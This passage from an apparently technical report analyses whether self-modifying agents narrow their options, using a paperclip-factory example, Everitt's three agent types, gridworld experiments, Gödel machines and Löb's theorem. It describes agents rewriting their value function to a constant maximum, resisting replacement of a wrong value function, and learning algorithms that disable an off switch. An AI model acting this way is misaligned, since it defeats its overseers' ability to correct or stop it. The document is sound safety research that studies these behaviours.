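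If no score is negative, the required gain in efficiency is never more than elevenfold. Nine designs picked at random from 99 have a one-in-eleven chance of including the best, so the expected best score among the nine is at least an eleventh of that among all 99.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, draws a similar distinction between agents. An "easy to please" agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible and mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while a "hard to please" agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants to make the few good ones more likely. The paperclip AI could be either. If nearly every design uses up the available metal, the AI is easy to please and should give up options for a small efficiency gain. If one design in a thousand far outproduces the rest, the AI is hard to please and should require a large gain before giving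 up 90 chances of finding that design.

### Futures that resemble one another

The calculation treats the 99 scores as independent, which they may not be. Thorstad's Dreamland case shows what can go wrong. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or a single shutdown state. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. By this reasoning, if the network's states are harmless internal activities such as counting sheep, designers could neutralise a dangerous agent by telling it about Dreamland.

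Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would notice that these states barely differ and would value them alike. If so, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the fact that designers usually represent shutdown as one state instead of many proves little.

The same problem affects the 99 designs. If they came in nine types, each with eleven nearly identical versions, a modification that kept one version of each type would lose almost nothing, and the AI should accept it for any noticeable gain. If the modification instead kept nine versions of a single type, the expected best would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in the uniform case, and the AI would have to become 1.8 times as efficient to make up for the loss. Both modifications remove 90 designs, but the AI's loss depends on how many independent chances of a high score remain.

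The calculation also assumes that the AI chooses at random which nine designs to keep. An AI that chose its own modifications would presumably not do this, since even a rough estimate of each design's output would let it give up the least promising ones. And if the offer stayed open, the AI could do what the factory AI did with its steel supply and find out which design was best before accepting a modification that preserved it.

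### Random goals and later choices

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, studies a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires he treats as a random sample from all possible desires. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts do. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In his illustration with three acts, the probabilities are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, starting with the act that leaves least to chance. An act that is certain to bring about one future receives that future's score, however good or bad. An act that might lead to many futures receives an average of their scores, which is usually middling, so the certain act is more often the best choice and also more often the worst.

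Going right has a three-to-one advantage at the fork because it leads to another choice, which the agent makes by its own standards. Gallow likewise finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. He also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

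Gallow also warns against inferring that an agent will pursue something because having it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that reasoning of this kind first needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The narrowing argument relies on the inference that Gallow rejects. Extra futures would be useful to the paperclip AI, but it would have to give up the efficiency gain to keep them.

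Tarsney, responding to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad, defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. He assumes only that the agent's goal favours no outcome in advance and is not indifferent among them all. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even run some risk to get it.

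But Tarsney stresses that most real choices involve trade-offs, in which neither set of options contains the other. The steel rebuild is a trade-off because it removes materials but adds speed, so his results about larger sets do not settle which of the two plants an agent would choose.

Nor can anyone fill the gap with a better measure of power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of agents about whose goals so little is known. With ten possible outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

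- **Exclusion:** the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely.
- **Promotion:** the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, and the other nine have a probability of 1/12 each.

An agent that dislikes one outcome and likes all the others equally prefers exclusion, because it guarantees a good outcome, while promotion leaves a 1/12 chance of the bad one. If the agent instead wants one outcome and places no value on the others, it prefers promotion, which gives the wanted outcome a 1/4 chance, compared with 1/9 under exclusion.

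Tarsney thinks that his positive results become more useful if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would tend to pursue such power unless doing so required large sacrifices or their prospects were already excellent. A modification that gave the paperclip AI that much power would hardly count as narrowing its options, because the AI could then build another aluminium plant.

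More recent work also leaves open whether an AI would act on a reason it has. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on whether an AI would treat the possibility of human override as a disadvantage, responds to Gallow by deriving the direction of the incentive without assuming any distribution over goals. But it accepts his point that an incentive's direction is not enough to predict behaviour without its size. Similarly, lost futures may count against a modification without outweighing the efficiency gain.

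### Whether every goal recommends open futures

Any sufficiently advanced agent, whatever its goal, should plausibly keep options open when keeping and considering them takes no resources, because it cannot predict which ones it will need. The bolder claim that it should therefore keep as many futures open as possible does not hold for many goals.

Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would better prepare her for all sorts of futures, but it would delay the milk, so by her own standard she should go to the shop.

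The advice can also be impossible to follow, since the factory AI loses some futures if it accepts the rebuild and others if it lets the offer lapse. It could keep the larger set of futures, but Dreamland shows how easily someone could inflate the count by dividing one future into many similar ones. To compare the two sets sensibly, the AI has to consider how many clips each future contains, and then it is just maximising expected value.

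Defenders of the claim sometimes add that an advanced agent should doubt its own goals. An agent with such doubts has a reason to preserve futures that rank low under its present goal, since it may later prefer them, but a maximiser with a fixed value function does not. If it expected someone to change its goal, it might even have a reason to remove those futures first, as the factory AI would scrap its plastic line.

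### Penalties for lost options

Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. They suggest that, for most goals, optimal behaviour tends to avoid breaking the vase straight away, because breaking it strictly reduces the available options. Earlier experiments had tested standard learning agents with one particular goal.

In one of the small grid environments that Jan Leike and colleagues built for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box stands between the agent and its destination. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never move it again. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent could still push it back. The reward depended only on how quickly the agent reached its destination, while a second score, hidden from the agent, also deducted points for leaving the box stuck. The two standard reinforcement-learning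 agents in the study learned the short route. Being able to move the box later would have added nothing to their reward, so their training gave them no reason to preserve that option.

The agents were doing well by the reward they had, so researchers who wanted different behaviour added a separate penalty for lost options. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in 2018. It reduces an agent's reward when the agent makes states harder to reach than they would have been under some baseline, such as doing nothing. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), by Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, proposed another method, which gives the agent a list of auxiliary goals besides its main one. The agent is penalised if an action changes how well it could pursue any of them, compared with doing nothing, even if the change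 is an improvement. In the paper's grid worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals made the agent avoid irreversible side effects.

Researchers later studied when agents would keep their options open without such a penalty. The theorem of Turner and colleagues gives one answer for agents that act optimally. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes this theorem and extends the theory to the behaviour that real systems learn.

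At the fork, a penalty of this kind can reverse the choice. Suppose again that A is worth 10, and B, C and D are worth 7, 4 and 1. Going left to A closes off the other three end states, and going right towards B closes off only A. If the agent loses one point for each end state it closes off at the fork, left is worth 7 and right is worth 6, so it still goes left. If it loses two points for each, left is worth 4 and right is worth 5, so it goes right. A paperclip AI with a large enough penalty would also refuse a rebuild that an AI valuing only clips would accept, but its value function would count options as well as clips.

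## Three model agents that can rewrite themselves

The factory AI judged the steel rebuild by predicting what it would do afterwards and counting the resulting clips by its present rule. Another agent might predict its future as though the rebuild would not change its behaviour, or score that future by whatever rule it would have by then. Everitt and colleagues define all three kinds of agent and prove how each behaves when it can rewrite itself at will.

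### Actions that choose the next policy

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. In the standard model, an agent follows one policy throughout. Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts, something the agent does in the world and the policy it will use to choose its next action. An agent that selects its present policy again leaves itself unchanged. In a second version of the model, the agent selects its next value function instead of its next policy, and from then on it does whatever is best by the new function.

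Ordinary learning is not self-modification in this model. A policy already specifies what to do in every history, including those in which the steel runs out, so an agent that switches to aluminium when it learns of this is still following the same policy.

The agent can make any modification at any time and knows exactly what it is installing. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overstate its powers, because if an agent with complete freedom refrains from harmful rewrites, a less capable one will have even fewer opportunities to make them. They also assume that a rewrite does not directly affect the environment or the score, so it can change the number of clips only by changing what the agent does afterwards.

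### Three forecasts

Write u for the agent's present scoring rule and π for its present policy, and u′ and π′ for the rule and policy that an action would install. V(h′, π) is the forecast for everything after the next history h′ if π makes the later choices. The three agents calculate the expected value of an action as follows:

- hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′ + γV(h′, π)]
- ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u + γV(h′, π)]
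- realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u + γV(h′, π′)]

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the scoring rule it will have at that moment, while the other two agents use their present rule throughout. Only the realistic agent expects to make its later choices using the policy it installs.

A hedonistic agent does best by installing a value function that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. No future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), and an agent that makes this change expects to receive exactly that total. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type in a new value function, sets its score permanently to 1 and no longer has a reason to play well. It would do this even if it foresaw its own later conduct, because the fault lies in how it scores the future. In the worst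 case, such an agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score.

An ignorant agent is indifferent to rewrites. It assumes that its present policy will make all its later choices, so it gives the same value to two plans that involve the same actions in the world but install different successors. It may therefore install a harmful successor by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits.

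If the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, it makes only harmless modifications, meaning that every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original value function. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor policy that would choose badly after one particular observation, such as a steel failure. Its original policy would do at least as well after every other observation and strictly better after a steel failure. Because the agent gives every observation some positive probability, the successor has a lower expected value and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The realistic chess player would therefore leave the bug alone, since it would win fewer games once it stopped caring about winning.

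The guarantee covers only histories that the agent can reach. Everitt and colleagues note that a successor may act badly in situations that its own actions prevent. A realistic agent can therefore expect no loss from giving up the ability to handle those situations. This matches the earlier rule for a longer list of plans, under which the factory AI could scrap its plastic line if plastic was never the best material.

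### The steel offer

To apply the steel offer to these agents, suppose it comes as a new program for the AI that runs steel 30 per cent faster but never chooses aluminium or plastic. As before, the AI has ten days, the steel supply has a 0.8 chance of holding, and the AI learns after day one whether it will hold.

The realistic agent makes the same calculation as the factory AI. It expects 1,120 clips from upgrading immediately and 1,216 from waiting, so it waits.

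The ignorant agent treats the upgrade as if it could undo it without loss. It assumes that it will go back to other materials if steel fails, because its present program would do so, and so it expects 1,228 clips from upgrading at once. It accepts the upgrade and averages 1,120 clips, 96 fewer than if it had waited. It accepts whenever the chance of steel is above 2/3, while the realistic agent requires a chance above 20/21.

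The hedonistic agent gives the same answer as the ignorant one if the upgrade is the only change available, because its scoring rule stays the same. If it can also rewrite the rule, it will change it to give every day the top score, whether the plant makes 130 clips or none, so the loss of aluminium no longer affects its forecast.

The narrowing argument therefore works only for a realistic agent, because the other two can give up useful options without taking the loss into account. But even the realistic agent upgrades at once when the chance of steel is 98 per cent.

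Everitt and colleagues mention another case in which a realistic agent may narrow its own options. Designers often make learning agents take occasional random actions to discover mistakes in their beliefs about the world. These actions usually lower expected value by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop taking them. It would then lose chances to learn that its estimate was wrong.

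The same foresight can make such an agent hard to correct. If its designers gave a realistic agent the wrong value function and later tried to replace that function, the agent would resist. A realistic agent that was supposed to learn its values gradually might also stop the process, if learning meant replacing the value function it was using to judge the future.

### Hibbard, Orseau and Ring

Everitt and colleagues strengthened an earlier theorem by Hibbard. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard studied an agent that always chooses the best available pair of an action and a next policy. He added the rule that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, since it has no reason to change otherwise. He proved that such an agent never changes its policy.

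Suppose another policy would do strictly better. Then it must do strictly better after some observation. Both policies have the same past at that point, so the advantage must come from the action and successor that the other policy chooses next. But the agent's own policy already chooses the best pair available there, which is a contradiction.

Hibbard's rule that an agent rewrites itself only for a strict improvement matters when the agent faces ties. Without the rule, his argument shows only that one optimal policy never rewrites itself, while Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is harmless, however it breaks ties. They also point out that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent never expects a rewrite by itself to be a strict improvement, so under Hibbard's rule it would leave itself unchanged without understanding the danger.

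Hibbard was building on *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, a 2011 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. Their agent can change its program but not its hardware, and it adopts whichever program has the highest forecast value. Hibbard notes that they do not specify what it does when several programs tie. His own proof also assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, which he describes as an issue in their work.

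Orseau and Ring later studied agents that are part of their environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits them with showing that unpredictable agents sometimes do better than predictable ones. Where that is true, an agent might benefit from rewriting itself because the rewrite changes what others can predict, and Hibbard's proof would not apply.

Hibbard's main concern was an agent that deceives itself. Ring and Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, and argued that an agent rewarded for what it observes would use it. Hibbard proposed that the agent instead score the state of the world as represented in a model it learns from experience. Such an agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate.

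In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a variable that is randomly set to true or false every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the current value. If it watches the variable, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and must guess the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it must guess every time and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to overwrite them. Hibbard adds that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would gain nothing from continued observation. It could give up its sensors without loss, much as the factory AI could give up aluminium if it were certain of its steel.

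### Why an optimal agent has nothing to gain

According to the theorem about realistic agents, later policies are exactly as good as the original one. They can't be better, because the original is already optimal.

For any agent that rewrites itself, Everitt and colleagues construct another that keeps a single policy and takes the same actions in the same circumstances. The two have equal expected value. For example, if an agent's program would replace itself with a cleverer one on day two, a single program could act in the same clever way on day two without any replacement. So being able to rewrite itself adds nothing to what such an agent can do in the world.

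A real system might rewrite itself because it cannot work out the best policy in the time it has, or because its present program uses too much computing power. Neither problem exists in these models, because the agent finds its best action without using time or resources. The agent would value two programs equally if they always took the same actions, even if one needed a thousand times as much computing power as the other. It might install the faster one to break the tie, but it would not expect to gain any clips by doing so.

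The models therefore cannot represent a real efficiency gain. A steel-only policy could remove aluminium from the AI's plans, but a change of policy could not raise output from 100 clips a day to 130 if the old policy could already use the faster methods. The steel offer put to the three agents used their ways of forecasting but added the extra speed from outside the models. A model could include that speed by treating the installation of faster machinery as an action in the world. The theorem about harmless rewrites would not settle whether the agent should take that action, so the agent would have to compare expected clips as before.

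Hibbard acknowledges that his framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, which an agent might alter to gain computing resources or to observe and act more effectively. He suggests that the agent's model of the environment should include this implementation, so that the agent can predict the results of changing it. The agent would then have to learn how its implementation affects its behaviour, which Everitt and colleagues assume it already knows. They list the same extension, an agent that learns which of its actions modify it, as future work.

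### Whisky and gold

A small experiment tested what learning agents do when they have to discover the effect of a self-modification for themselves. In another environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues placed an agent on a grid with a gold coin and a flask of whisky. Reaching the coin earns 50 points and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 100 steps. Drinking the whisky earns five points, and the agent loses one point with every step. The whisky also raises the agent's exploration rate (the share of actions it takes at random) to 0.9. The agent can see whether it has drunk the whisky.

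The whisky is worth drinking only if it delays the agent by fewer than five steps, but it makes the agent walk almost at random, which usually causes a much longer delay. The grid doesn't change, but the agent can no longer reliably carry out a plan of more than a few steps. In that sense the agent trades future options for an immediate reward, and unlike the steel rebuild, the whisky brings no lasting gain in efficiency.

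Leike and colleagues trained two main algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, on their set of environments. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, learns "off-policy", meaning it estimates the value of the best possible behaviour even while it behaves differently. A2C learns "on-policy", from the results of what it actually does. They also ran a version of Rainbow with the update rule of Sarsa, an on-policy method.

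Q-learning and Sarsa both revise their estimates after each step, but they use different forecasts of what comes next:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Q-learning's estimate resembles the ignorant agent's forecast because, after a drink, it still values the agent's position as though the agent would walk straight to the gold. Sarsa's estimate includes the stumbling, as the realistic agent's forecast does. Consistent with this, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) reports that in the 2017 experiments Sarsa took such modifications to the agent's actions into account and Q-learning ignored them.

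One parameter setting shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on its forecast. Leike and colleagues made Rainbow learn from one step at a time, because a version that learned from three steps at a time would quickly avoid the whisky. Three-step learning uses more of the rewards the agent actually receives, so the forecast reflects some of the agent's drunken behaviour.

Langlois and Everitt later repeated the test on a smaller grid. Random moves do less harm there, so they biased the drunken moves away from the gold. They trained each algorithm 15 times. Two of the algorithms were forms of Sarsa. "Empirical" Sarsa learns from the action the agent actually takes next, and "virtual" Sarsa learns from the action its policy would have chosen. They also tested evolution strategies, which try whole policies and keep those that earn the most. In a second environment, an agent could disable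 an off switch that had a 50 per cent chance of stopping it on its way to the goal.

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes |

The results depend on whether the algorithm learns from the actions it chose or from the actions that took place. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning does not explain them, because virtual Sarsa learns on-policy but still drinks the whisky. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, given enough experience of every action in every position, learn the policy that would be best if nothing ever altered their actions.

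In the off-switch environment, the algorithms that avoided the whisky also avoided human interruption, which is the drawback of foresight that Everitt and colleagues had described. A designer can get good behaviour in both environments, but only by choosing how each change appears to the learner. If the experimenters recorded the whisky's effect as part of how the world responds to an intended move, Q-learning would learn to avoid it too.

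These experiments are weaker evidence about an agent that faces a permanent change. The successful algorithms learned to avoid the whisky over many episodes and started each new episode sober. The factory AI cannot try the permanent rebuild and then start again with its old machinery, so it has to foresee the result before it rebuilds.

Researchers have since given the task to agents built on language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in new tests on the original environments. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the instructions describe the whisky only as an "item" worth five points and do not mention that it makes later moves random. The word "whisky" might give a language model a hint, so the neutral label makes the agent rely more on experience.

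### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall slightly short of this, and found that the outcome depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes.

An agent with imperfect optimisation may choose an action that is not the best, as long as it loses no more than a small amount ε of expected value:

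Q(chosen action) ≥ Q(best action) − ε

An agent with imperfect knowledge always takes the action it calculates to be best, but an input to that calculation is inaccurate. Its value function may be wrong by up to ε at each moment, the probabilities it gives to events may be wrong by up to ε, or it may give too little weight to the future.

Tětek and colleagues proved that a self-modifying agent with imperfect optimisation may, by step t, have an expected loss as large as

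min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

where the second term is the most that any future can be worth. The limit grows exponentially because the agent discounts later losses. If its future conduct will lose δ from step t onwards, that loss counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent tolerates a loss of up to ε at the start, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

Suppose the paperclip plant will run for ever, each day scores at most 1, and γ is 0.9. The whole future is then worth at most 10. Take an agent with an ε of 0.1, or 1 per cent of that total. Someone offers it a new program that works normally for 44 days and then shuts the plant permanently. Measured on day one, the shutdown lowers the value of the future by slightly less than 0.1, so the agent may accept, even though it gains nothing. Measured on day 45, the shutdown removes all of the future's value. A perfect realistic agent with the same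 γ would refuse, because it tolerates no expected loss, however small.

An agent that could not rewrite itself would be safer, provided that its program stayed within ε of the best choice on every later day. On day 45 it would choose again, still within ε of the best choice. The self-modifying agent has left that choice to a successor, whose error may exceed ε.

Imperfect knowledge does not cause this deterioration. An agent that optimises perfectly with a slightly wrong value function will reject any successor that does worse by that function, for the reason Everitt and colleagues gave. Its successors therefore pursue the same goal, and the error stays the same size. Similarly, an agent with inaccurate beliefs installs only successors that are optimal according to those beliefs.

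Tětek and colleagues first show that if an agent's forecast for every policy is within ε of the truth, it loses at most 2ε. It can overrate its chosen policy by ε and underrate the best one by ε, but no more. They then work out how far each kind of inaccuracy can distort the forecasts. A value function that is wrong by ε at each moment can lose the agent 2ε/(1 − γ), and wrong probabilities can lose it 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). Neither formula contains t. With γ at 0.9, the limits are:

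| Imperfection | Day 1 | Day 23 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.1 below the best | 0.10 | 1.02 | 10 |
| Value function wrong by up to 0.01 a day | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Wrong probabilities can do more damage at first, but imperfect choices can eventually destroy all the value. The decline is slower if the agent gives more weight to the future. With γ at 0.99 and an error again 1 per cent of the maximum, the limit reaches total loss after about 460 steps instead of 45.

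The exponential limit also applies only on average over what the agent might observe, and a single unlucky case can be much worse. In the factory, a rebuild that removes the other materials without adding speed loses 600 clips if the steel fails, cutting output from 1,000 to 400. An agent that tolerated an expected loss of ten clips could accept the rebuild whenever the chance of failure was below one in 60.

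When ε is zero, the bound reduces to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, except that it holds with probability 1 instead of with certainty. The difference could matter for an agent that assigned zero probability to some observation. If it considered a steel failure impossible, it could scrap its aluminium line and still count as a perfect optimiser. Everitt and colleagues' definition of belief excludes this case by requiring every observation to have a positive probability.

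These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that agents of this kind will not necessarily perform so badly. They assume that the agent can install any policy and that no human corrects it. An agent that valued only its discounted total would not regard the decline as serious, since it lost at most ε by its original standard. The decline matters to people who want the system to work well in the long run and used discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

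Even so, the result weakens the prediction that an AI would refuse to narrow its options. A real system makes some errors when it compares plans, so it could accept a modification whose harm lay far enough in the future. In Tětek and colleagues' model, an agent that knew about its own errors would not necessarily be more reluctant to modify itself, because it would be just as prone to error when it reasoned about its mistakes.

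## A machine that changes itself only when it has a proof

A self-modifying agent that makes small errors can approve a successor that ruins it 45 days later. A stricter design would require the agent to prove that a change is an improvement before making it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described such a design and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas of arithmetic that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

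### The parts of the machine

The machine has a single life, divided into time steps. Its original software has two parts. One deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. In the paperclip factory, this part would choose materials and run the production line. The other, a proof searcher, looks for rewrites worth making.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements that the machine accepts without proof. They cover:

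- the hardware, and how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the rewards that the machine can receive, and the costs of its computations and actions
- the environment, as far as the designers know it, with probabilities where they are unsure
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and logic
- the machine's original software, including the proof searcher
- the goal

A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity. Schmidhuber points out that some programs print their own text.

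The usual goal is the expected total reward from the present step t to the end of the machine's life at step T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Schmidhuber calls u a utility function, but in this report's terms u is an expected value and the total reward is the value function. Since u accounts for the time and other resources that computing uses, a program that reaches the same decisions in half the time can score higher. The agents that Everitt and colleagues studied could not gain this way, because choosing actions took them no time or resources.

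The machine searches for proofs by running many small programs that generate them, giving more time to those it initially rates as more promising. Searching through all proofs in order of length would take exponentially longer as the proofs grew. The machine can build a proof only through a few fixed instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect step. One of these instructions turns the current contents of its memory into a theorem, so the machine can use what it has observed, such as this morning's steel delivery.

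### Switching now or continuing to search

Together with each proof, the searcher constructs a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. The machine runs the candidate only after proving a "target theorem":

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof and preparing to switch also take time.

If the machine does not switch, its proof searcher keeps running and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of any later rewrites the unmodified machine might make. A rewrite fails the test if it would rule out a much better one. In the factory, the machine compares upgrading now with waiting.

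Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that the machine makes after proving a target theorem has a higher u than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This is because the machine must prove that switching is better than continuing, and continuing includes the option of adopting an alternative later. Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites won't be destructive because the first proof already covers all the later changes that the first change leads to.

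"Globally optimal" here means optimal only in comparison with whatever this searcher would find using the time and memory it has. A better searcher might have found something else. The result also depends on the axioms, which can be consistent but wrong about the factory, for instance by implying that steel never runs out. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove to be better.

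### The steel offer as a theorem to prove

Suppose the machine has correct axioms for the ten-day factory, and they imply that no rewrite can make more than 130 clips a day. At an 80 per cent chance of steel, switching now yields an expected 1,120 clips and waiting for the news yields 1,216. The target theorem is therefore false, so the machine cannot prove it and keeps its old machinery. If the news is good, switching on day two yields 1,170 clips and waiting another day yields at most 1,140, so the machine switches and gives up aluminium for ever.

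At a 98 per cent chance of steel, switching at once is worth 1,282 clips. A plant that keeps its old machinery on day one can average at most 1,265 clips, however well it uses the news. Switching must therefore be better, and the machine does not have to predict exactly what its searcher would do if it waited. Schmidhuber likewise notes that a proof only has to establish which of two values is higher, and the machine need not calculate either.

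The decision can reverse if the machine searches for proofs slowly. Suppose it could prove that it would not finish the day-two proof before the plant closed. Waiting would then be worth only the 1,000 clips from never upgrading. At an 80 per cent chance of steel, the machine should accept the rebuild immediately, because it could not use the option that waiting preserves.

Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine accepts any change that it can prove makes things no worse. The difference matters if the steel is certain and a rewrite only deletes the aluminium software. The strict machine keeps the software because deleting it brings no gain, but the relaxed machine may delete it.

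### Deleting the proof searcher

A machine that deletes its proof searcher loses every later improvement the searcher might have found. Schmidhuber accepts that deleting it can still be the right choice. In some environments, repeating one simple action as fast as possible forever earns the highest reward, so the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the searcher. In a later overview, *2006* (2007), he writes that the machine can be designed so that even such rewrites are globally optimal.

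Whether the machine should delete the searcher depends on what the searcher is still likely to find. Suppose the factory has nine days left and the searcher uses resources that could make two clips a day, or 18 in total. A 1 per cent chance of finding an improvement that adds 1,000 clips is worth ten clips on average, so the machine should delete the searcher if it can prove this estimate. A 5 per cent chance would be worth 50 clips, so it should keep searching. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases a machine would only speed up parts of its searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs.

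The global optimality theorem therefore does not support a general refusal to narrow future options. Under Schmidhuber's rule, a machine gives up options, even its ability to improve itself, whenever it can prove that doing so raises u.

### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore any improvement that is useful but cannot be proved useful in its formal system. A machine with limited resources must also ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful in time.

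Schmidhuber is not troubled that the machine rejects changes it cannot prove useful, since he thinks humans cannot do much with such changes either. But people often adopt changes on good evidence, without a proof. An engineer who had tested a new scheduling program on a million days of past deliveries would probably install it. The Gödel machine could do the same only if its axioms let it prove from the test results that the new program would increase its expected reward.

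A designer could require a weaker proof. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a system's changes to itself should carry proofs, so that people can prove properties of the system even though it rewrites itself. One such property might be that the plant never loses its aluminium line, which is much easier to prove than that a rewrite is the best available. Other researchers, including Yin, Wang and colleagues in *Gödel Agent*, have built practical systems inspired by the Gödel machine.

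### Löb's theorem

A more specific problem arises when a rewrite produces a successor that also acts on proofs. The present machine could try to justify the rewrite by reasoning that the successor will make only changes it has proved to be good, that whatever it proves is true, and that its changes will therefore be good. If both machines use the same proof system, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the present machine from proving the second step.

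Let T be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

The formula in brackets means that if T proves P, then P is true. T can prove this formula only when it can also prove P itself, even though nobody would use a proof system they expected to prove falsehoods.

The argument uses a self-referential sentence. Suppose T proves □P → P. Gödel's methods provide a sentence L that T proves is equivalent to □L → P.

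1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → P. It can check its own proof of L, so it proves □L as well, and therefore P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives □L → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L, and P follows from step 2.

If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the formula □P → P means that T is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

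### Approving a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to self-modification and calls the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Agents "tile" if each one builds a successor with the same important properties, as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent that has a default action and an intelligent component it does not fully trust. The component may suggest another action, but it must supply a proof that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent follows the suggestion if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the default action.

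The designers can easily justify this arrangement, because the agent takes either the default action or one that is provably at least as good, and they believe that the proof system proves only truths. But the agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor built in the same way. For every action the successor might take, the agent would need to prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true), where P is the statement "this action is at least as good as the default". By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove all these formulas would also prove that every action, including the worst one available, is at least as good as the default.

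*A simple model of the loebstacle* examines a chain of agents that use the same proof system and can each continue, quit or explode. Ideally every agent would continue. But an agent that continues relies on the next one not to explode, and the next one would explode if it found a false proof that exploding was best. To rule this out, the earlier agent would have to prove that no such proof exists, which can amount to proving that its own system is consistent.

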